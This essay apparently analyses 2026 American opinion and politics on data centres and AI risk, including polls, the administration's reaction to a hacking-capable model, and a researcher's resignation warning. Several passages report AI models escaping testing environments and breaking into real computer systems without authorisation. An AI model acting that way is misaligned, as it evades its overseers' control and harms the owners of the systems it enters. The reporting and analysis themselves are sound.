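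None of this tests whether higher bills cause opposition, because Miklian compared counties by their projects. Gallup's regional figures are too crude to help. Opposition was lowest in the West (63%), where PJM doesn't operate, but the Midwest (76%) and the South (75%) both mix PJM's customers with people on other grids. A good study would compare towns on either side of a boundary between two utilities, where people follow the same local news but pay different prices. If opposition rose more on the side where bills rose more, residents would have been responding to their bills.

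### What the party split can show

Democrats accounted for much of the rise in environmental concern that AP-NORC measured, according to *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026). Concern was already more common among Democrats in 2025, at 49% compared with 36% of Republicans, as Geman reported for Axios. In a July 2026 poll, 53% of Kamala Harris voters and 33% of Donald Trump voters opposed a data centre within three miles of their home, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*.

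A split like this suggests that people are taking cues from their party, particularly as Trump has vocally supported data centres. Differing values could also explain it. In Gallup's survey, opposition was 78% among people worried about the environment and 52% among those who weren't, and Democrats tend to worry about the environment more. To separate the two explanations, a pollster could compare Democrats and Republicans who are equally worried about the environment.

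Values usually change slowly, so they explain a lasting gap between the parties better than a sudden one. If the gap widens within a year, something else must have changed. It could be a cue from a politician or new information that matters more to people who already care about the environment.

Party cues can't explain why Republicans have moved in the same direction as Democrats. Between December 2025 and April 2026, support for building data centres nationally fell from 56% to about 50% among Republican-leaning voters in Change Research's surveys, despite the president's enthusiasm. By April most Republicans opposed building them locally. In Miklian's analysis of the November ballots, 29 of the 38 places with matching election data had voted for Trump in 2024. In Trenton, Ohio, where Trump won 77% of the two-party vote, almost 80% of voters chose the restrictive side.

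Some politicians changed their positions after voters did. Josh Shapiro, Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, promoted a $20 billion Amazon investment in data centres in June 2025. In August 2026, while seeking re-election, he announced strict rules on data centres' electricity costs, water use and transparency. His Republican opponent went further and promised a statewide moratorium. Most voters in Change Research's national survey had opposed local data centres since at least December 2025, so these candidates seem to have followed public opinion more than they led it. Their speeches could have strengthened that opposition once both were campaigning on the subject.

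### Whether data centres stand in for AI

Some people may oppose data centres because they are the only part of AI that a town can vote on. Pluribus News reported that Mandela Barnes, a candidate for governor of Wisconsin, called them "some sort of physical manifestation of everything we have ever been worried about". The complaints about "soulless" buildings in Cygnal's focus groups seem to support this explanation. Mills adds that hearing that data centres run GPS navigation and Netflix did little to persuade some participants, because those services already worked. That is a reasonable objection to building another data centre. Focus groups are small and can't show how common such feelings are.

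Larger surveys give mixed results. Only 14% of data centre opponents told Gallup that a negative view of AI was among their reasons. In April, Change Research told some voters that data centres power technologies such as AI and gave others a description that didn't mention AI. Opposition to building data centres nationally was 55% in the first group and 51% in the second, and opposition to local building barely differed. This test is weak because many people in the second group would have thought of AI anyway.

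The researcher Andy Masley reviewed polling data and concluded that the backlash was mainly about local harms such as bills and noise, according to TechSpot's *Data center backlash isn't about AI, it's about who pays the bills* (2026). A Navigator Research survey suggests otherwise. Among people with a favourable view of AI, 52% supported a local data centre and 21% opposed it, while the public as a whole was almost evenly divided. That doesn't prove that views of AI cause views of data centres, since someone who generally trusts technology companies might like both.

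A November 2025 survey designed by the Harvard political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere compared support for data centres with support for other kinds of large project. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports that support for a local data centre averaged 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.37 for a petrochemical plant and 0.57 for a car factory. People's expectations about quality of life were nearly three times as strongly related to their support as any other factor, including electricity prices. But those expectations may partly reflect support itself, because someone who dislikes a project for any reason will probably expect it to make life worse.

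Another way to test whether opposition to data centres stands in for opposition to AI is to offer to remove the local harms and see whether people change their minds. *People against data centers are really opposed to a 'bad bargain'* (Fernandez, 2026) reported that three-quarters of respondents in one survey said they would be more supportive if developers offset those harms. Two months later, Heatmap News' *Data Center Developers Can't Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) reported that Trump's proposed "data center dividend" appeared to have backfired. Refusing the money doesn't show that residents' real objection is to AI, since a payment doesn't make a building quieter and they may doubt that it will arrive. A more informative test would be to offer the same town a car factory with the same noise, water use and effect on bills. Any extra opposition to the data centre would then have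 to come from something other than those local harms.

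## Comparing attention with evidence in two episodes of 2026

Two episodes from 2026 can be compared because enough of the facts and reactions in each have known dates. In the spring, the Trump administration, which had mocked AI safety, began talking about testing models before their release. The people paying attention then were a small group of officials, some of whom had private briefings. In September, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that drew more than 100 million views, and a large part of the country paid attention.

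### Six tests

Six comparisons together can help show whether political attention follows evidence or fashion, though none can settle the question alone. Each has a confounder, something else that could produce the same result.

| Test | What we should see if attention follows evidence | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Attention rises after the facts come out | Insiders hear first, or something else changed at the same time |
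| Repetition | Like messages get like attention, whenever people send them | No two messages are identical, and facts build up between them |
| Dose | Stronger facts get more attention | Strong facts are often vivid as well |
| Reassurance | Reassuring facts lower attention | Few people hear reassuring facts |
| Conversion | Informed people and former sceptics change their minds | Their interests changed, or new people took their jobs |
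| Persistence | Concern lasts after news coverage falls | Organisations can keep a forgotten subject going, and a war can crowd out a live one |

Suppose someone had read the 1998 report on the dam to the town council in 2010 and been ignored. The newcomer read the same report this spring, so its contents can't explain why the council listened this time. But if the leak had appeared since 2010, the council had a good reason to listen. So failing the repetition test doesn't prove that attention follows fashion until someone has checked what happened between the two readings.

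Whether sceptics become alarmed can be the most informative test, because their alarm is much less predictable than that of people who have long given warnings. A politician who has warned about the dam for years might call a new leak alarming 95% of the time if it is serious and 90% of the time if it is trivial, a likelihood ratio of about 1.06. A politician who has mocked such warnings might call it alarming 40% of the time if it is serious and 5% of the time if it is trivial, a ratio of 8. The 5% assumes that the sceptic has no other reason to change sides, such as an election.

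The tests also overlap, so six passes are not six independent pieces of evidence. For example, a sceptic who changes their mind the day after inspecting the dam passes both the timing and conversion tests with one event.

### What the administration said and did

Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, whose writer discloses having a fiancé who works at Anthropic, collects officials' earlier statements. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, spoke of a "doomer industrial complex". Trump had revoked President Biden's order on AI safety testing on his first day back in office. In June 2025 the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

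The first reported sign of change came about a week before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the model with unusual hacking skills. Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly questioned the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies about the security of AI models (Varghese, 2026, *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release*). The Miami Herald (2026) reported that on 7 April, the day of the announcement, Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve met Wall Street leaders and urged banks to use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems.

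Officials then tried to find out how much of the story was true. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A Trump adviser quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said one aim was to "determine what is bullsh-t". By early May the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft's products, and the White House was resisting Anthropic's plan to give the model to more companies.

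The administration also began to discuss rules. One plan would have required the Pentagon to test models used by federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI evaluate models before their release. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said officials were studying an order that would require future models to be proven safe before release, "just like an FDA drug". A former US science envoy called the shift "a 180", according to Goldman's *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (2026).

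Trump called off a planned executive order on 21 May (Fortune, 2026) and signed another on 2 June. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, found the new text largely similar to a leaked draft, except that it cut the government's early access to powerful models from 90 days to 30. Access was voluntary in both versions. The final order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), also rules out using the early-access provisions to create a "mandatory governmental licensing" requirement.

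### Testing the spring episode

Officials weren't relying on public facts, so the call to the chief executives could pass the timing test even though it came before the public had heard of Mythos. Anthropic said it had been discussing the model's abilities with the government, and TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* reports that Vance grew more concerned after a White House briefing on Mythos. The test for Vance should therefore use the date of that briefing. If the briefing came before the call, the sequence fits the evidence explanation.

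However, the White House team also changed at about the same time. Sacks left the job of AI czar in late March, and Wiles and Bessent took over the role. Tech Brew notes that people saw them as more hands-on and security-minded. A new team might have changed course without any new model, but Vance had been in office throughout and changed his position too. Goldman also reports that officials framed the new testing much more around immediate threats to national security than around existential danger. That narrow focus makes sense if officials were reacting to Mythos, which showed that a model could hack but showed little about whether AI would escape human control. A general change in mood would probably have raised concern about other dangers as well.

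The proposal itself is the closest example of the same message being repeated. Biden's order had required companies to share safety test results with the government. Trump's officials scrapped that requirement in January 2025 but considered something similar in May 2026. Mythos arrived and the staff changed between those dates, so either could explain the renewed interest.

It is harder to judge whether stronger evidence drew more attention. The models of 2025 could already hack, and Claude Opus 4.6 made a notable jump in February 2026, but the administration's stance did not visibly change. Mythos Preview was a bigger step and got a bigger response. We would expect this pattern if attention rises with the strength of the evidence, but two steps are too few to show that it does.

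CSIS attributes the order's delay and its softer terms, including the cut from 90 days to 30, to objections from technology executives and people inside the administration who feared losing ground to China. There was also reassuring news that might seem to explain the change, such as Mythos Preview finding only a single minor flaw in curl. Given those objections, the episode doesn't test whether that news had any effect.

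The best sign that officials were responding to evidence rather than fashion is that some of them changed their position. Vance and the administration as a whole had publicly opposed this kind of worry. Bessent raised the alarm partly in private, where it could win no votes. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that he thought the White House's top cyber official was responding too slowly to Mythos. Officials could also check Anthropic's claims with the model itself, so they had less need to copy anyone.

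Public pressure alone is a poor explanation for what the administration did in April, even with midterm elections approaching. The public already wanted more regulation before Mythos appeared, and the administration seems to have resisted that pressure in March. YouGov (2026), a polling firm, interviewed 1,099 adults between 31 March and 2 April and found that 75% wanted AI more regulated.

Not everyone changed their mind. In late May Sacks was still calling unnecessary regulation the "biggest threat to innovation in America" (quoted in CGTN, 2026). The change also persisted only modestly. The June order directed agencies to set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities and a clearinghouse for software flaws, and such arrangements can outlast the worry behind them. But CSIS concluded that concerns about Mythos had done "very little" to change the administration's overall approach.

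### Coxon and the earlier resignations

Coxon, 27, announced his resignation on X on 8 September after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he complained their safety work was inadequate to the pressure the companies were under, but didn't call it fake.

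Coxon's resignation can naturally be compared with two earlier ones. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling future AI, left in May 2024, and Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February 2026. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the view counts for their posts, and another Axios *Scoop* (2026) gives Coxon's on the day after he resigned.

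| | Leike, May 2024 | Sharma, February 2026 | Coxon, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views on X | 6.1 million | About 1 million in 48 hours | Over 115 million by the next day |
| Role | Senior safety researcher | Head of a safety team | Researcher, four months at Anthropic |
| Main message | Safety had lost out to "shiny products" | "The world is in peril" | AI's own builders believe it could kill everyone by 2030 or so |
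| Data centres | Hardly a political issue | Opinion starting to turn | Most people opposed to one nearby |

Coxon's post got about 19 times as many views as Leike's and more than 100 times as many as Sharma's, though he was the most junior of the three. The counts can include repeat views by the same user, and they cover different periods, but neither problem could plausibly explain a gap this large.

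The size of the gap is still weak evidence of how much more persuasive the post was. Suppose a post spreads in rounds, each reaching 1.5 times as many new readers as the one before. If people share another post a third more often, each of its rounds reaches twice as many new readers as the one before. After 16 rounds, the second post's newest audience is about 100 times the size of the first's, because (2 ÷ 1.5)¹⁶ ≈ 100. A post could also gain a similar lead if a few prominent accounts shared it early.

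Leike complained about one company's priorities, while Coxon wrote about everyone's death, so Lichtenberg goes too far in calling Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's. Sharma's letter was vaguer than either. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) calls it "cryptic" and notes that he didn't specify why he was leaving. Coxon also left two months before any of his company shares would have vested, which made his warning harder to dismiss as marketing.

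The platform explains less of the difference in attention. All three posted on X, and Sharma did so only seven months before Coxon, so a change in X's audience or software would have to be recent and very large to explain it. Someone with X's internal data could check how much its software promoted each post.

Coxon's colleagues also backed him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, found such responses more shocking than the resignation. Hubinger's estimate added little evidence about the risk, since Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, had already put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%. But it was unusual for a current safety lead to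 say this about their own employer's work, and the statement gave reporters a second story by the next day.

### What the summer's incidents added

New evidence emerged between Sharma's departure in February and Coxon's resignation in September. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had got out of testing environments and into real computer systems, according to an Associated Press report on PBS when Coxon resigned. Readers therefore had better reason to take such a warning seriously in September than in February.

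An open letter from July helps show how much political attention those incidents could draw on their own. After OpenAI's models had escaped, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The incident was recent and the signatories had far more authority than Coxon, but Lichtenberg reports that none of the earlier warnings brought such an immediate response from both parties.

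This suggests that the incidents weren't enough to produce September's reaction. The comparison isn't perfect, because "deliberately pacing" is a much duller phrase than "gambling with our lives", and METR's detailed findings about the break-in came out in August, after the letter. But September's reaction still does badly on the dose test, because a junior researcher's opinion drew a bigger political response than a collective warning from senior people with fresh evidence.

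Timing gives a mixed result. Nothing about the technology is known to have changed on 8 September. Anthropic published its account of a fourth unauthorised break-in on the 9th, too late to have started the surge. The surge came weeks after the main facts, so it could be a delayed response to them or a response to the post.

Most of the politicians who spoke up hadn't changed their minds. Senator Bernie Sanders had already proposed banning superintelligence, and Representative Ted Lieu "renewed" an existing push for an AI kill switch, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. The exception was Senator Ted Cruz, one of the loudest advocates of beating China in the AI race, who called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed. His shift is some evidence that attention followed new evidence, but the election was eight weeks away and voters had already turned against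 data centres.

### Were people voicing what they already believed?

Some people who worry about AI describe September as a preference cascade. They say many Americans had long feared that AI might kill everyone, and Coxon made it acceptable to say so. If they are right, anonymous polls should have found widespread fear beforehand and little change afterwards.

Many adults worried that AI would end the human race, but the share who did changed over time. In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) put the figure at 43% that November. By the end of 2024 it had fallen to 36%, as MarketingProfs reported. YouGov later found that concern had risen again after March 2025.

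YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares responses to the same question in 2023 and in a later round in 2026. Concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. The conservative figures are what a preference cascade predicts, since anyone on the right who spoke up in September could have been drawing on a worry that was just as common three years earlier. A preference cascade does not predict the 19-point rise among liberals, because that is a change in what people tell an anonymous interviewer.

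New evidence alone doesn't easily explain that split either, because liberals and conservatives had access to the same reports of models breaking out of tests. Liberals may have already trusted the companies less, or grown more suspicious of AI as Trump embraced it. Concern in the whole population dipped in 2024, so concern among conservatives could have fallen and then recovered, even though their figure looks flat.

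Coxon's warning could account for part of the rise in concern among liberals only if YouGov did its interviews after 8 September, though concern had already begun to climb in 2025.

The much larger apparent jump in the September polls is not a reliable measure of rising fear, because Jain and Quinnipiac University Poll asked different questions. In early summer, Jain found that 27% of voters thought AI likely to cause human extinction. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appeared on 16 September, and at the end of the month Quinnipiac reported that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. A chart of the three figures would show fear nearly tripling in four months, but someone who puts the risk at 5% could sensibly say no to Jain's question and yes to Quinnipiac's. "Concerned" is also ambiguous, because people can use it to mean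 that an outcome is probable or that it would be terrible.

The September headlines may not all describe separate polls. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported a Politico poll on whether AI could destroy humanity. The 63% in Common Dreams and the "about two-thirds" in The Express Tribune were published within two days of that article and may well be the same result. If so, the three reports are one piece of evidence that fear was widespread after Coxon's post. None of them shows that fear was less widespread before it.

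The preference-cascade account fits the AI companies best. Hubinger wrote "we really do earnestly believe", and Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". They were reporting a view they already held, and each public statement made the next one less risky. The July letter shows that many employees were already willing to sign something milder. The preference-cascade account probably explains some of the talk among the wider public, but it can't explain the rise in liberals' private concern.

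### From the accord to December

On 29 September, three weeks after the resignation, Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that he called "morally binding". It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as formalising self-regulation in response to a run of safety failures. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

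Coxon may have helped to make the subject urgent, but the summer's incidents seem to have shaped the pact's terms. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the companies promised to work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which is a fair description of what had gone wrong in the summer. Coxon's main charge was that companies were racing towards superintelligence, but Trump used the same occasion to back a rapid expansion of data centres.

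Public opinion gave Trump another reason to act before the election. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said slowing AI development would be good. (Quinnipiac's 73% comes from a different question.) Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of independent safety standards for AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

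AI still drove few votes in November, when it came last in Cygnal's survey. It had been a low priority all year, so the result was not a collapse from a September peak.

The government's response lasted longer than the uproar. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the White House said on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls were due by the end of January. Officials were therefore still working on the subject three months after Coxon resigned. The public may have stopped thinking about it by then, since Peters and Hogwood found that government activity often peaks long after public concern does. To find out, YouGov would have to ask its extinction question again once coverage had died down.

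### Results and verdicts

| Test | Spring: the administration and Mythos | September: Coxon's resignation |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Probably passes, depending on the date of Vance's briefing | Mixed, since the reaction came weeks after the main facts |
| Repetition | Weak pass, because the proposal to test models revived after Mythos | Fails, though the messages and the background differed |
| Dose | Weak pass, with a narrow response to a narrow fact | Fails, because a stronger warning in July drew less |
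| Reassurance | Not tested | Not tested |
| Conversion | Passes, with Vance the clearest case | Weak pass, with Cruz the main convert |
| Persistence | Partly passes, in a much reduced form | Partly passes for government, unknown for public concern |

The September entry for reassurance is blank because METR's finding that misalignment risk was low as of July came out only in October. Any later fall in concern could have had many causes, and few voters would have heard of a technical review.

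In the spring episode, new evidence was very probably the main reason officials became worried about hacking. A reasonable estimate of the probability is 85%, with most of the remainder assigned to the change of staff. The weakness of the June order seems to have had more to do with lobbying and competition with China.

Records of who saw what, and when, could overturn this verdict. If Vance arranged the call before anyone had briefed him on Mythos, the timing test would fail and the estimate should drop to perhaps 50%. It should also drop if Wiles and Bessent started drafting a testing policy as soon as Sacks left. The verdict would be stronger if evidence showed that officials who had used the model were more worried than those who had only heard about it.

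September is less clear. The most likely explanation, at about 60%, is that the break-ins over the summer were new evidence but needed Coxon's post, and the people who shared it, to get this much attention. Without the break-ins, the post would probably have drawn more attention than Sharma's but not shaken Congress, and in the several weeks before the post, the break-ins had not caused such an uproar. There is perhaps a 30% chance that the reaction would have been about as large with no break-ins at all. In that case it was late recognition of a warning that Hinton and others had been giving since 2023, or fashion helped along by anger at data centres. The remaining 10% is the chance that the break-ins were about to cause the same alarm anyway and Coxon happened to speak first.

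Several kinds of data would change those numbers. The 10% explanation would be more likely if daily search figures showed that interest in AI escaping control was still climbing in early September rather than fading after July. Researchers could also ask people who shared the post why they had believed it. If most mentioned the break-ins, new evidence played a large part, and if most mentioned how many others were sharing it, fashion did. A third wave of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) survey would also help, because the centre asked the same core questions in February and March and again in June and July, before Coxon resigned. If concern jumped in the autumn and dropped back by the following spring without any reassuring evidence, the case for fashion would be much stronger.

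## Whether it matters who raises the alarm

Much of the argument in autumn 2026 was about who was giving the warnings and what they stood to gain. Some critics called the alarm a moral panic or a sales pitch, and some defenders answered that the critics worked for the industry. A speaker's motive affects how much their word should count, but it can't settle whether AI is dangerous.

### Moral panic and proportion

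Hammer (2026) argues in *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* that fear of AI jumped within a year, that the industry's own leaders encouraged it, and that it is baseless. Hammer concludes that politicians should resist it, as Trump did when he called it a "hoax".

The evidence for the jump is poor. Hammer compares a December 2025 poll, in which Americans split about evenly over data centres, with a September 2026 poll in which 63% thought AI could destroy humanity. Those are different questions, and YouGov had already found 46% worried about human extinction in April 2023. The claim about industry leaders is better supported, since Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had both just called for a slowdown. Hammer argues that the fear is baseless by comparing it to the Salem witch trials and Covid lockdowns, but gives no estimate of the risk.

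The sociologist Stanley Cohen made the term "moral panic" famous in 1972, in a study of how Britain reacted to fights between two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers. In 1994 Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda proposed five criteria for identifying a moral panic.

| Criterion | What it requires | The American alarm about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | Many people are worried | Met, at 73% in September |
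| Hostility | People blame an identifiable group | Largely met, since many want a crackdown on AI companies |
| Consensus | Wide agreement that the threat is real | Largely met, with majorities in both parties |
| Volatility | The alarm arrives and fades suddenly | Attention jumped in September, but worry was common by 2023 |
| Disproportion | The alarm exceeds the danger | Depends on the size of the danger |

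A town that found a real leak in its dam and blamed the builders could meet the first four criteria. An alarm is a mistake only if it is out of proportion to the risk, and judging that requires an estimate of the risk that doesn't come from the alarm itself.

Expected deaths give a rough way to compare AI extinction with road safety. About 40,000 Americans die on the roads each year, which is 4 million over a century. A 1.2% chance that AI will kill all 340 million Americans within a century gives about the same expected number. If attention should be proportional to expected deaths, someone who puts the chance at 0.01% should give AI extinction less than a hundredth of the attention they give road safety, while someone who puts it at 5% should give it about four times as much attention as road safety.

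Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, cite a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. These answers can't simply go into the calculation, because the question had no deadline and combined the two outcomes. The researchers could also be wrong. But given their answers, anyone who calls the concern baseless needs to give an argument.

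The quality of the public conversation is a separate matter. Sharp calls anxiety about AI rational but describes the ten days of talk that followed Coxon's resignation as "absurd and irresponsible".

People who say that AI still gets too little attention need an estimate of the risk too. Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, looks for one in forecasting records. He argues that we should listen to the experts who fear catastrophe because they have been right about AI for ten years, while those who called it a con or a bubble have been wrong. A record is a better guide than a motive because anyone can check it. But nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes, since there haven't been any. The experts' record consists mostly of predictions that models would improve quickly, and people who expected fast progress and a good outcome were right about that too.

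### What a speaker's interest does to a warning

If a speaker would give the same warning whether the danger was grave or slight, the warning has a likelihood ratio of 1, and listeners learn nothing from it about how serious the danger is.

Suppose AI researchers conclude that the danger is grave 60% of the time if it is grave, and 30% of the time if it is slight. Learning that one of them honestly believes it is grave then doubles the odds that it is (a likelihood ratio of 2). A public statement that the danger is grave may raise the odds by less.

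| Situation | Chance of a warning if the danger is grave | If it is slight | Ratio | A 10% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning pays, so all believers and 80% of the others do it | 92% | 86% | 1.07 | 11% |
| Warning is costly, so a third of believers and nobody else do it | 20% | 10% | 2 | 18% |

Even if the speaker had to sacrifice more to give the warning, the ratio would not rise above 2, because the sacrifice deters people who don't believe what they are saying but not people who are sincerely mistaken. The same reasoning applies to reassurance. If an investor would call AI safe whether or not it was, their saying so gives listeners no evidence that it is.

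### Company chiefs, departing staff and advocates

Critics who see the alarm as marketing think company chiefs belong in the first row of that table. Messer (2026) argues in *The death of humanity* that everyone telling the extinction story is selling something. Ball argues more carefully, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, that journalists assume the people who build AI must know best, and that the companies have exploited this trust by presenting themselves as geniuses whose product is uniquely powerful. In Ball's view, the public has therefore accepted the industry's framing of the subject without examining it.

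Ball is right that reporters seldom asked how Coxon or Hubinger could know what they claimed. Ball's claim that the industry imposed the story is less convincing. Ball's own examples of earlier warnings include the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the physicist Stephen Hawking, and Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, none of whom spoke for an AI company. Ball also thinks the technology companies now seem to believe the story. If they do, their warnings are sincere, and the remaining question is whether those warnings are accurate.

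It isn't clear that the message sells anything either. Hammer thinks business schools should teach it as an example of how not to market a product. The message could still impress investors, or lead to rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion and are moving towards selling shares to the public, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). But worry and investment can rise together without the worry causing the investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then led to more concern about the risk.

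Company chiefs have reasons both to exaggerate AI risk and to play it down, so a general warning from one of them is weak evidence. Amodei's warnings carry slightly more weight because they have varied. He rejected "thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way" in a January 2026 essay (RealClearWorld, 2026), but by September he was calling for a slowdown. Anthropic's report that its own models had broken into other organisations' systems was better evidence than either statement, because it embarrassed the company and contained details that outsiders could check.

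Departing staff often give something up, as Coxon did by leaving before any shares vested, so they probably mean what they say. But the companies employ many people, and the public hears mainly about those who leave with a public warning. Suppose there are 2,000 researchers, and each has a 0.4% chance per year of resigning with a public warning if the danger is grave and a 0.2% chance if it is slight. At least one such resignation is almost certain either way, and only about 1.02 times as likely if the danger is grave. Eight in one year would be nearly 5 times as likely if the danger is grave, provided the researchers decided independently. The ratio would be lower if they were following one another.

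Advocacy groups depend on donations from worried people, so they have a financial interest in raising the alarm. Many of their staff were worried before anyone paid them, so the belief probably came first. Even so, a group founded to warn about AI will keep warning whether the news is good or bad, so one more warning from it adds little. We would learn much more if such a group announced that some danger was smaller than it had thought.

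### Election money and the backlash

Both camps also paid for political advertising, mainly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes the two main networks. Leading the Future supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also one of its largest donors. Public First supports stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

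Sledge reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a related nonprofit, on the condition that it not spend the money on elections.

| What the money was for | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups in both camps | Over $180 million | Campaign Legal Center |
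| AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats | $79 million | Stan |
| Both networks' spending in the primaries | $50.7 million | Sledge |
| Public First's support for Alex Bores in New York | About $15 million | Stan |
| Leading the Future's campaign against Bores | Over $8.1 million | Stan |

White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, reports a combined figure of $250 million for cryptocurrency and AI, of which $170 million was for cryptocurrency. The remaining $80 million matches Stan's figure but doesn't independently confirm it, because Stan's figure comes from a tracker that White runs.

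Bores had co-written New York's AI safety law, and the side that wanted stronger safeguards spent nearly twice as much on the race as its opponents. Bores still lost to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety. Donors funded both camps, and their spending doesn't show that either group of donors is wrong about AI.

These advertisements are a poor explanation for the public's fear. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found one that praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". A voter would learn nothing about AI from either slogan. However, election records leave out most grants to researchers and campaigners.

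After Coxon's post, several critics said that safety fears were a campaign bought by donors. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, replies that the description fits the critics just as well. Johnston, who sympathises with the safety advocates and concedes that many of their groups are well funded, collected more than 10,000 tweets and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling the advocates a "doomer cult". All nine spiked right after the resignation. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to Leading the Future, the White House, or Andreessen and Horowitz's investment firm.

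This shows that people with a stake took part, but not that they were behind the whole backlash. Johnston searched for accounts making these arguments, so the sample can't show what share of the criticism came from the industry. Some of the most frequent posters had no known ties to it. A post with 173 million views would provoke a burst of replies even if nobody had organised them. Payments or shared drafts would be better evidence of coordination.

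### Whether fear of extinction hides nearer harms

Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, warns that people who blindly believe talk of extinction will miss real risks, such as economic or social upheaval. The complaint is at least three years old. *Big bang, low bar* quotes an editorial from the journal Nature that called on people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The argument holds only if people have limited attention and talk of extinction draws it away from nearer harms rather than from sport or celebrity news.

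*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the second claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms, its benefits, or nothing at all. The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harms didn't fall, and in one experiment they rose.

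The only sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This did not recur in the third and largest experiment, where their ratings were 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance.

These participants rated each risk separately, so they could worry about all of them, whereas a legislature with only a few free days has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to official agendas, funding and regulators' attention. The best evidence from 2026 suggests that talk of extinction did not distract from present harms, since September's White House accord included promises about hacking, a harm that had already occurred. But nobody knows what the companies would have signed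 without the extinction scare.

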